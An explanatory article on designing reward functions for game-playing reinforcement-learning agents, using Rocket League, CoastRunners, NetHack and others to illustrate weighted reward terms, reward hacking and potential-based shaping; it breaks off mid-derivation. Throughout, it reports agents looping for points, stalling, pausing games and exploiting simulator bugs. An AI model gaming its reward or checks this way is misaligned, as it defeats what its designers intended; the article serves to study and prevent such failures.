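# Reward function design for game-playing agents: combining reward terms that are hard to exploit and that reward good play in general

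## What a reward function is and why designers combine several terms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number, its reward, after every action. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. For a game-playing agent, a person usually writes the rule by hand, often in a few dozen lines of code. Training pushes the agent towards whatever the rule rewards, whether or not that is good play.

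Rocket League, a 2015 video game by the studio Psyonix, is a convenient example because it is football with cars and its rules are quick to learn. Each player drives a rocket-powered car in a closed arena and tries to knock a very large ball into the opponents' goal. Teams have one to four players, and the team with more goals after five minutes wins. Cars can jump and use their rockets to fly. The rockets burn "boost", which players collect from pads on the floor. A fast car can also demolish an opponent by ramming it, which takes that opponent out of play for a few seconds.

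### States, actions and the return

At each step of a game, an agent observes the state and chooses an action. In Rocket League, the state includes the position and speed of the ball and of every car, and an action is a combination of throttle, steering, jump, boost and the other controls. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from the state, and training changes that policy. The game's physics advance 120 ticks a second and agents commonly choose a new action every eight ticks, so an agent makes 15 decisions a second and 4,500 in a five-minute match.

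The agent should not simply grab the largest reward on offer at the next step, since a good move often pays off later. Training therefore aims at the return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 10 and γ is 0.9. The return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. If the 10 came first and the 1 last, the return would be 10.81, so the agent learns to get the larger reward sooner when it can earn the same rewards in either order.

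In practice γ is much closer to 1 and is easier to think of as a half-life. In *Lucy-SKG*, Moschopoulos, Lazaridis and colleagues (2023) trained a Rocket League agent with γ at about 0.995, which halves the value of a reward for every ten seconds of delay. A goal worth 10 points counts as 5 if it is ten seconds away and 2.5 if it is twenty seconds away. They chose this half-life so that the agent would hurry to score but still look some way ahead.

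Discounting also keeps the total of an endless stream of rewards finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is about 217 at a ten-second half-life. Because future rewards are unknown, many training methods also have the agent learn a value function, which estimates the return likely to follow from each state. They then make actions that turn out better than the estimate more likely.

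### The weighted sum

Designers seldom write the reward as a single quantity. The usual form is a weighted sum of several reward terms,

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ = Σ wᵢRᵢ

where each Rᵢ measures one thing about the play and its weight wᵢ sets how much that thing counts. A small working example comes from RLGym's *Training an Agent*, the tutorial of a free software library for training Rocket League agents. Its reward function has four terms.

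| Reward term | What it measures at each step | Weight | Most it can pay in one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the air | 1 if the car is off the ground, otherwise 0 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Speed towards the ball | The car's speed in the ball's direction, as a share of top speed | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Ball speed towards the goal | The ball's speed towards the opponents' goal, as a share of top speed | 0.1 | 1.5 |
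| Goal | 1 when the agent's side scores | 10 | 10 |

The goal term is an event term, which gives a reward once, when something happens. The other three are continuous terms, which give a reward at every step for as long as a condition holds. Both speed terms never go below zero, so a car is not penalized for driving away from the ball. This is sensible because defending often requires it.

The weight of an event term is the reward for one occurrence, while the weight of a continuous term sets a rate, and small rewards given fifteen times a second add up quickly. At the tutorial's weights, a car that drove at the ball at top speed for 67 seconds would earn as much as a goal. A car that managed to stay airborne for the whole five minutes would earn 9 points, slightly less than a goal.

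A larger weight on chasing the ball can reverse this comparison. With the same ten-second half-life, a car that could chase the ball at full speed forever would earn 0.01 × 217, or about 2.2 points, from the chase, which is much less than an immediate goal is worth. If the weight rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the chase is worth about 10.8 points, more than the goal. Since a goal ends the training episode and stops all further reward, the best policy for this idealised car would then be never to score.

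Only the ratios between weights determine which policy is best, because doubling every weight doubles every return without changing their order. The overall size of the weights can still affect how smoothly training runs. O'Reilly's *Rewards*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists scale and magnitude among the things to consider in a reward signal, along with frequency and the potential for exploitation.

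Designers choose the weights without a formula. Moschopoulos and colleagues set theirs by experiment, after studying recorded play, mapping the reward from each term across the arena, and comparing the terms' ranges. Their event weights are 10 for a goal, −3 for conceding one, 1.5 for a shot, 2 for demolishing an opponent, −2 for being demolished by one, and 0.05 for touching the ball, so 200 touches equal one goal. A separate term with a weight of 0.25 rewards a touch according to how much it speeds the ball up towards the opponents' goal, and penalizes a touch that sends the ball the other way.

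A limitation of adding reward terms is that the agent can collect each one separately. Moschopoulos and colleagues give the example of a car that should line the ball up with the goal while staying close to the ball. A sum rewards the car even when it does only one of these. They therefore multiply some terms together and add the product to the sum as its own term.

### Why wins alone teach a beginner so little

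A result-only reward depends only on the outcome of the game, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It measures exactly what the designer cares about, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from it alone, over a very large number of games. But for an agent that is just starting to learn a game like car football, this reward almost never distinguishes a better action from a worse one.

An untrained policy presses buttons more or less at random. It gets no reward until it scores, which requires finding the ball and hitting it in the right direction. Researchers call such rewards sparse. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, defines sparse rewards as those that arrive only after a long sequence of specific actions. Its example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent is rewarded only when it finds an object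 or reaches the exit of a room. An agent that explores by random variation stays near where it started, so it never reaches a reward it could learn from.

An attack in Rocket League can fail completely or narrowly. In one failed attack, the car sits still. In another, it drives at the ball at full speed for four seconds, hits it and stops, and the ball travels towards the goal at half its top speed for two seconds before it strikes the post. With a goal term alone, both attacks earn 0. With RLGym's four terms, the first earns 0 and the second earns 0.01 on each of 60 steps for the drive and 0.05 on each of 30 steps for the ball, or 2.1 points before discounting. Training can then favour the second attack, which is closer to scoring.

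A goal results from many decisions, and the agent also has to work out which of them contributed to it. Goals happen a few times in a match if at all, and Moschopoulos and colleagues point out how hard it is for the agent to trace the chain of events behind one. If the designer rewards only the result, that chain is as long as the match. With a discount half-life of ten seconds, a win five minutes away counts at kick-off for about a billionth of its full value, so the designer must also move γ much closer to 1. The agent then has only one number from which to judge 4,500 decisions.

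With intermediate terms, an agent tends to acquire skills in order. Moschopoulos and colleagues saw this in the length of their training episodes, which ended at a goal, after 45 seconds without a touch, or after five minutes. Episodes first grew longer because the agent had learned to hit the ball, which prevented the 45-second cutoff, and later grew shorter because it had learned to score. Learning was still slow by human standards. They trained for a billion steps, a little over two years of non-stop play, and did not consider the result a challenge for people.

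### Every added term is a stand-in

Adding terms that guide learning is called reward shaping. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on shaping for groups of agents, defines two forms of it. The designer either adds a shaping term F to the original reward R, so that the agent receives R + F, or replaces R with F. The main purpose is to speed up learning, but the paper notes that shaping can also change what the agent learns. This side effect causes most of the difficulty in reward design.

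Designers base the shaping terms on what they know about the game. Good players reach the ball quickly, so the designer rewards speed towards the ball. This speed tends to accompany good play when players are already trying to win, but it isn't good play in itself. Moschopoulos and colleagues criticise this term because a car that rushes at the ball may knock it towards its own goal. The RLGym tutorial describes its ball-speed term as a reward for hitting the ball towards the opponents' goal, but the code checks only how the ball is moving, so the agent gets the same reward when an opponent's bad clearance sends the ball that way.

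*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that even a careful designer cannot close all such gaps, because the designer's true preferences are too complex to write down exactly and the agent always optimises a proxy, an approximation of them. In car football, this assumption fits the shaping terms better than the result, since "score more goals than the other side" is short and exact. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) warns that careless shaping can redefine the task, so that the best policy under the new reward no longer does what the designer intended. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives the same warning but also counts the agents that mastered the team game Dota 2 among the successes of shaping.

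*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a toy problem to show that a small error in the reward function can change which policy is best. The problem has three states: a common state, an instrumental goal that is useful only for getting further, and a terminal goal. Reaching the terminal goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time back in the common state. Suppose the reward function also gives M/20 per step at the instrumental goal. An agent that stays there averages M/20 per step. An agent that goes on to the terminal goal receives M once per round trip, so its average is lower if the round trip takes much longer than twenty steps. The best policy is then to stay at the instrumental goal forever. This result depends on the long wait and on measuring success by average reward, so it does not show that every intermediate reward is harmful. It does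 show that when designers weight a term, how often the agent can collect it matters as much as its size relative to the main reward.

### Two demands on the sum

A designer wants the weighted sum to be hard to earn without playing well. This means asking, for each term and for the sum, what the easiest way to collect it would be and whether an agent that did only that would still be on course to win. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) names three failures that recur in rewards of this weighted form: reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose; redundancy, in which several terms measure much the same thing and so reward it more than once; and preference misalignment, in which the weights rank outcomes differently from the way the designer would.

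The designer also doesn't want the sum to depend on a few moments. If the attack described above had ended in a goal, the agent would have received 12.1 points, 10 of them in just one of the ninety steps. An agent with such a reward function learns mostly from rare, large rewards that it can hardly predict, and it learns as much from a lucky bounce as from a well-aimed shot.

These demands conflict. Goals are hard to fake but happen far less often than touches, which are easy to get. If Moschopoulos and colleagues had raised their touch weight from 0.05 to 1, a beginner would have had plenty of feedback from its first minutes of play, but ten touches would have been worth as much as a goal.

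## How agents exploit a reward term

If ten easy touches earn as much as a goal, an agent may learn to keep tapping the ball instead of trying to score. This is called reward hacking, and it is common enough that researchers keep lists of examples. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) drew on about 60 examples and named three causes: shaping terms that change which policy is best, descriptions of the desired result that leave something out, and bugs in the simulator. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, many of them cases of reward hacking. They separate flaws in the reward function from flaws in the game because designers usually fix them in different places.

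### Collecting the same reward again and again

The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

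Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled forever on a course with no lagoon or a slightly different layout of targets. A designer therefore can't find this kind of flaw by reading the reward function alone. The flaw also depends on how quickly the targets come back and how far away the finish is.

A small calculation shows how these quantities interact. Suppose a target is worth 1 and the agent can hit one every 10 steps, starting 10 steps from now. With γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth

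0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + … = 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.5

Suppose also that the finish is 200 steps away, and that reaching it earns a bonus B and ends the episode. Discounting reduces the bonus to 0.99²⁰⁰ × B, or about 0.134B. The agent does better by finishing only if 0.134B is more than 9.5, so B must exceed about 71. With k steps between targets and d steps to the finish, the general threshold is

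B = γᵏ / (γᵈ(1 − γᵏ))

Below this threshold, the best policy is never to finish. Each extra lap earns the same target reward and delays the bonus by the same 10 steps, so if one lap is worthwhile, the next one is too.

| Case | γ | Steps to the finish | Steps between targets | Value of circling forever | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.99 | 200 | 10 | 9.5 | 71 |
| Lower γ | 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 1.5 | 42,600 |
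| Higher γ | 0.999 | 200 | 10 | 99.5 | 121 |
| Nearer finish | 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 9.5 | 26 |
| Farther finish | 0.99 | 400 | 10 | 9.5 | 527 |
| Faster targets | 0.99 | 200 | 5 | 19.4 | 145 |
| Slower targets | 0.99 | 200 | 20 | 4.5 | 34 |

At γ = 0.99, the bonus needed doubles with every 69 extra steps to the finish. A low γ shrinks the value of a distant finish almost to nothing, but a high γ makes the endless laps worth more. For this course, the bonus needed is smallest when γ is about 0.995, and even then it must exceed 53, so the designer can't remove the loop by adjusting γ alone.

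The threshold is also only a minimum, because it applies to an agent that has already learned what both options are worth. Early in training, an agent hits targets long before it first reaches the finish, so it may settle into the loop even when the bonus is above the threshold.

### Caps, cooldowns and time costs

A cap limits how many times the agent can collect a reward. If only the first three hits count, circling earns at most 2.5 points. After that, only finishing earns a reward, so the agent finishes for any positive bonus. If the bonus is below 71, it still makes the three laps first, so the cap limits the detour to 30 steps but doesn't remove the incentive to take it. The agent also needs to observe how many rewarded hits remain. Otherwise, the same situation will sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not, and the agent can't tell why.

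A cooldown sets a minimum wait between rewards. With a 50-step cooldown, the bonus needed falls from 71 to about 11, and with a 100-step cooldown it falls to about 4. But all the targets must share one cooldown. If five nearby targets each have their own 50-step cooldown, the agent can visit them in turn and collect one every 10 steps, which raises the bonus needed back to 71. In CoastRunners, the targets already took time to reappear, and the agent timed its circle to match the delay.

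A time penalty subtracts a small amount c at every step. Circling forever incurs a total discounted penalty of c/(1 − γ), or 100c at γ = 0.99, whereas finishing stops the penalty after 200 steps. The bonus needed to make finishing the better choice falls to about 71 − 100c. With c = 0.1, the penalty cancels the reward of 1 for each lap before discounting, but the bonus needed falls only to 61 because the agent is also penalized on its way to the finish. With c = 0.5, it falls to 21.

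A heavy time penalty can also lead an agent to end the episode early, for example by crashing on purpose. At c = 0.5, the agent loses about 43 points after discounting on the 200-step trip to the finish. It loses nothing by crashing immediately, so finishing is better only if the bonus exceeds 323. A designer who penalizes time must therefore also make a deliberate crash score worse than finishing.

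A penalty may not deter an agent from repeating a behavior if the behavior also earns back what the penalty takes away. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a set of platforms. One agent learned to jump off the edge when an enemy was next to it, because the enemy would follow. The jump cost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent kept repeating the cycle.

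Rewarding the score can also lead an agent into a loop when no target respawns. To win the dungeon game NetHack, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. A reward for winning is too sparse to learn from, so designers commonly use the score instead. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 NetHack competition for agents, many of the high scorers stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

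### Gains that cost nothing to undo

An agent can also collect reward in a loop if a term rewards progress but does not punish the reverse. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted in a University of Toronto lecture, they explain that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, it collected reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away.

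In the lecture's example, the agent loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns an extra 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward therefore earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each pair gains the agent 1 point. Without discounting, 200 moves back and forth earn as much as reaching the goal, and the agent can continue until the episode ends.

The RLGym tutorial's reward for speed towards the ball has the same gap. A car that kept driving at the ball and backing away could collect the reward about half the time. With a discount half-life of ten seconds, doing this forever is worth at most about 1.1 points, half as much as an endless chase. A goal is therefore worth more if the car can score within about 32 seconds. The reward's small weight makes the gap mostly harmless, but a car with no prospect of scoring would still gain from exploiting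 it.

Agents exploited a similar gap in the reward for the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Its designers rewarded agents for reducing an enemy's health or shields, but the shields of one faction, the Protoss, grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped killing these enemies and instead let their shields recover, then shot the shields down again.

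The usual fix is to penalize the agent for riding away from the goal by as much as it is rewarded for riding closer, so that a full circle adds up to zero before discounting. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that are not derived from a potential function, which gives each state a numerical rating.

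### Stalling to avoid a loss

When a reward function penalizes damage but not delay, an agent can score well by putting off anything risky. *Reward Shaping* (cmcour, 2026) describes an agent for Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player fights monsters in turns. One version of the reward function penalized lost health and gave a small reward for each kill. Monsters attack when the player ends a turn, so the agent played useless cards to delay ending its turn. Fights that take a reasonable player five or six turns lasted more than 40. The agent lost less health per turn than a normal player, but harmful effects built up over the long fights, and it won only 40–50% of them.

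The next version subtracted 2 points for a full health bar's worth of damage and 0.01 for every turn. It also gave −1 for a defeat and between 1 and 2 for a victory, depending on the health left. Fights shortened to 4–8 turns, and the win rate rose to 70–85%.

The turn penalty alone is fairly weak, since a 40-turn fight loses only 0.34 points more than a six-turn fight. Losing a full health bar takes away 2 points in damage and 1 point of the victory bonus, so stalling for the extra 34 turns would still increase the total reward if it saved more than about 11% of the agent's health and the agent went on to win. The penalty for defeat probably helped as well, since long fights often ended in defeat. The developer changed several terms at once, in training runs of an hour or two, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

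Discounting can cause stalling even when the only reward is for the game's result. At γ = 0.99, a loss of −1 counts as −0.90 if it is ten steps away and as −0.13 if it is 200 steps away. An agent that can no longer win therefore maximizes its return by losing as late as possible.

Pausing the game is an extreme way to exploit a reward term. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that played Nintendo games by searching through possible button presses rather than learning a policy. It looked for presses that would increase certain numbers in the console's memory, which Murphy's software had picked out from a recording of his own play. In Tetris, the program stacked the blocks badly, paused just before the next one would have ended the game, and never resumed. In Bubble Bobble, on its last life, it paused for about a thousand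 frames until its search found a promising continuation. Murphy suspects that pausing also scored as modest progress, because some numbers, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

A time limit can end such episodes. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes a bug in the Atari simulator that could leave BattleZone stuck for more than 20 hours with no reward. The paper recommends stopping an episode after five minutes without any reward. Moschopoulos and colleagues' 45-second cutoff for episodes without a touch is similar. These rules end episodes in which an agent does nothing, but they would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat, which scored regularly.

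### Rewards for the appearance of success

A reward function can only react to what its code detects, and an agent may find an easier way to earn the reward than the one the designer intended. To encourage exploration, Peter Whidden gave his Pokémon Red agent a reward for every new screen. The code compared a shrunken copy of each screen with stored copies and gave a reward if none was close enough. The agent soon left its starting room, but then stopped at a spot in the first town where the animated water, flowers and people kept producing screens that counted as new. As Whidden explains in Dharna and colleagues' collection, he solved the problem by requiring a larger difference between screens.

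The same collection includes a case from Minecraft, where an OpenAI agent received a reward whenever a target item appeared in its inventory. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without the player having made it. The agent learned to use this trick to get the reward, but it couldn't use these items to make better tools. It had first learned to imitate human players from a large set of videos. A version trained further on the opening minutes of play did not learn the trick, perhaps because it had already learned to make the basic items properly.

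A reward term based on a language model contributed to an exploit in NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues had a language model judge what looked like progress in the game and trained a reward model on its judgements. They used this reward to help an agent find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded in 40% of games, far more than earlier methods, but it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so every monster's appearance kept changing. Eventually a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, and the game's code counted the task as complete.

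The loophole was in the check for the Oracle, not in the language model's judgements. Earlier agents had trained with the same check without finding it. The researchers suspect that the additional reward made their agent explore more thoroughly and reach rarer parts of the game. If so, a better exploration term can expose a flaw in another term that had seemed safe.

### Bugs in the game

An agent can exploit a bug even when the reward measures the right result. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, one team earned reward for staying hidden and the other for finding them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that the agents received no direct incentive to use objects, but over tens of millions of episodes they learned to build shelters from boxes and use ramps to climb over walls.

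The agents also learned to exploit the simulator. Dharna and colleagues report that the first version of the playing area had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving the area. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they were off the ground. The hiders learned to force a ramp through the outer wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, so the seekers could no longer use it.

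The StarCraft agents found a similar escape in an experiment without shaping. They learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, and the game's competent built-in AI then took over and fought for them. Their results improved, and the researchers initially thought the agents were learning to fight. The researchers fixed the exploit by changing the rules at the boundary, not the reward function.

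A bug can also make the average score misleading. After another training run on Q\*bert, Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw the agent complete the first level and then jump about, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million. The researchers could not explain the bug even after watching the play. It appeared in only eight of 30 test games with the same policy. Most of the 30 games ended with low scores, but their average was about 263,000.

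Whether an exploit counts as a failure depends on the researchers' goal. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent's use of a loophole doesn't matter if researchers only want to compare learning algorithms on Atari scores, but it does if they want an agent that plays the game as people understand it.

### How safe can a stand-in be?

All these repairs came after someone had noticed the exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could choose a proxy that leaves nothing to exploit. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. They call the pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

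J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The policy π then has the higher proxy return, although π′ has the higher true return. If no such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and increasing the expected proxy return can never decrease the expected true return.

In their example, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean (attic, bedroom and kitchen), and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because although it gives no reward for the kitchen, it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. In this example, leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe only if their value can't outweigh that of the rooms it still rewards.

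The robot has eight policies, one for each set of rooms. An agent that can choose at random has infinitely many, which makes a safe proxy much harder to find. Suppose the designer of a car-football agent values a win at 10, a draw at 2 and a loss at 0, but the proxy gives 10 for a win and 0 for anything else. An agent that always draws averages 2 per match on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. An agent that wins one match in ten and loses the rest averages 1 on both. The second agent scores higher on the proxy, although the designer prefers the first.

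Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Expected return is linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair, because it is the sum of each pair's reward multiplied by its discounted number of visits. An agent that can vary its action probabilities freely can shift these visit counts slightly in any direction the game allows. Given two linear measures, some such shift raises one and lowers the other, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Over the set of all policies, a useful proxy that ranks policies even slightly differently from the true reward is therefore always hackable.

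The result still holds if the designer considers only policies close to the best under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies. It does not hold for a finite set of policies, such as all the fully deterministic policies in a game with finitely many states and actions. For any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But the proof does not show that the designer's own proxy is unhackable, and many training methods adjust action probabilities continuously, so the policies they search do not form a finite set.

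Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training never comes near either of them. They cite an earlier study in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The theorem therefore cannot be used to predict whether a particular reward function will fail in practice, but it means that a designer can almost never guarantee in advance that a weighted sum of proxies is safe to optimise without limit.

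*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise together. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. CoastRunners fits this definition well, because points and progress probably go together among people trying to win the race, but an agent that seeks only points stops racing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that, under its assumptions, a reward function repaired by its method is not hackable.

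Whether a behavior counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy, however. The stalling card player won 40–50% of its fights, while an untrained agent won 1 or 2%, so the stalling would not count as reward hacking with the untrained agent as the reference.

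## Paying for progress instead of events

Ng and colleagues turned the fix for the circling bicycle agent into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer writes a potential Φ that rates how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state s to the next state s′, it receives the original reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. The agent gains reward when its situation improves and loses reward when it gets worse. A touch or a shot earns nothing as such and counts only through the change it makes to the state.

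### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps, all that remains is

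γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless game, γⁿ shrinks to zero, so if Φ is bounded, the whole sum is −Φ(s₀). It depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence. If two policies have returns of 6 and 4 under the original reward and Φ(s₀) is −5, their returns with shaping are 11 and 9.

Shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. This also holds from any state in the middle of a game. Ng and colleagues write this as Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and Q′ is the same quantity with shaping. Subtracting the same Φ(s) for every action in a state doesn't change which action is best.

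They also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the game moves between states or about the original reward, no other form of shaping can guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Potential-based shaping also fits the exception in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, because the shaped reward ranks all policies in the same order as the original.

### What has to hold when the episode ends

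If the game stops after n steps, the cancellation leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which the agent can influence by choosing where to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Leaving out the previous state's potential, which is the same in both cases, the agent receives 1000γ for entering the first state and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the first state, despite its reward of 0, for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

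An earlier proposal was to give no shaping reward on the last step. Grześ points out that this only moves the problem back one step, to the potentials of the states just before the end. He instead sets Φ to zero wherever the episode stops. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(s), which cancels the shaping reward or penalty the agent has accumulated.

Grześ treats the state where a time limit interrupts play as an end state, so its potential must also be zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the ordinary potential there and calculate that after 324 steps at γ = 0.99, the leftover is at most about 4% of the largest potential. The choice should depend on whether the limit ends the game or only the training episode. A final whistle ends a match, whereas a cutoff that only keeps training episodes short interrupts a game that would have continued,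 and the agent can use its value estimate for the rest of that game.

### A direct attack and a loop

In an arena 100 metres long, a simple potential is Φ = −d/10, where d is the ball's distance in metres from the opponents' goal. The potential is −5 with the ball in midfield and 0 at the goal. This example uses γ = 0.99 and treats each stage of an attack as one step to keep the arithmetic short.

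In a direct attack, the ball goes from 50 metres to 40, then to 20, then into the goal, so Φ goes from −5 to −4 to −2 to 0. The shaping rewards are

- 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04
- 0.99 × (−2) + 4 = 2.02
- 0 + 2 = 2

and their discounted sum is 1.04 + 0.99 × 2.02 + 0.9801 × 2 = 5, which is −Φ(s₀).

Now suppose the agent takes the ball from midfield through 40 metres to 20 metres, then back the same way. The shaping rewards are 1.04, 2.02, −1.96 and −0.95, which add up to about 0.20 after discounting. This loop doesn't increase the total shaping reward, because a direct attack that starts after it earns only 5 × 0.99⁴, or 4.80, which brings the total to the same 5 points. The agent also earns a discounted total of 5 if it repeats the loop forever, or if it never touches the ball and receives 0.05 at every step.

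The returns of these policies then differ only because of the original reward. With a goal worth 10, the direct attack returns 14.8 and the endless loop returns 5. One loop before the attack reduces the return to 14.4 because the goal comes later.

An agent can receive a positive reward for conceding a goal. Suppose the ball goes from midfield to 70 metres, to 90 metres, and into the agent's own goal. The episode ends there, so the potential must be zero, and the last step gives back 9 points. Even with Moschopoulos and colleagues' penalty of 3 for conceding, the agent receives +6 at that moment. Its total return is still only 2.1, less than the 5 it would get for doing nothing, because it lost points on the way. But an agent that hasn't yet learned to connect those earlier losses with the final reward may wrongly learn that conceding is good.

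### Three near relatives

Designers often use simpler terms that resemble F. A plain difference leaves out the discount factor. A gain-only reward counts improvements but ignores losses. A state reward depends on how good the situation is at each step, whether or not it has changed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares potential-based and state rewards on a locomotion task, calls the state reward "direct reward shaping".

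Their returns for the same attack and loop are as follows. The state reward uses 10 − d/10 so that it is never negative. The attack's return includes the 9.8 points that a goal is worth after discounting.

| Shaping term | Formula | Direct attack and goal | One loop | Looping forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 14.8 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Plain difference | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 14.7 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
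| Gain-only | max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) | 14.7 | 2.98 | 75.6 |
| State reward | 10 + Φ(s′) | 33.5 | 24.7 | 625.6 |

An agent can farm both the gain-only reward and the state reward. With the gain-only reward, it must keep moving the ball back and forth. With the state reward, it earns even more by stopping the ball 20 metres out and staying there, for about 798 points. A goal would have to be worth hundreds of points to compete with that.

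The plain difference is much safer, although it isn't quite neutral. It equals the potential-based term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which is a state reward at 1% of full strength. Looping forever earns 1.3 points, while leaving the ball in midfield would earn nothing. However long the game lasts, this extra part can change the return by no more than the range of Φ, which is 10 points here. That is enough to change which of two similar strategies scores higher. If two attacks take equally long, the plain difference gives a higher return to the one that gets the ball forward early than to the one that builds up from the back. The course-progress term in Gran Turismo is also a plain difference, with distance along the track in place of the ball's position. Designers can make the correction just by multiplying Φ(s′) by γ, so there is seldom a reason to leave it out.

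Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the gain-only reward in two small grid mazes where an agent has to find the one gap in a wall or in a strip of lava. They calculate that an agent can get a return of about 2.0 by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares, comparable to the return for reaching the exit. In 20 training runs with this reward, no agent learned either maze. With the same distance measure in the potential-based form, agents reached the exit in 97% of the final test games in the wall maze and 61% in the lava maze.

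### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what the potential contributes to learning. Consider two agents that learn by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and corrects them after every step. One agent receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but each of its estimates starts higher by Φ(s). After an action with reward r, the shaped agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

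r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The other agent's estimates are Q + Φ, so it corrects in proportion to

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

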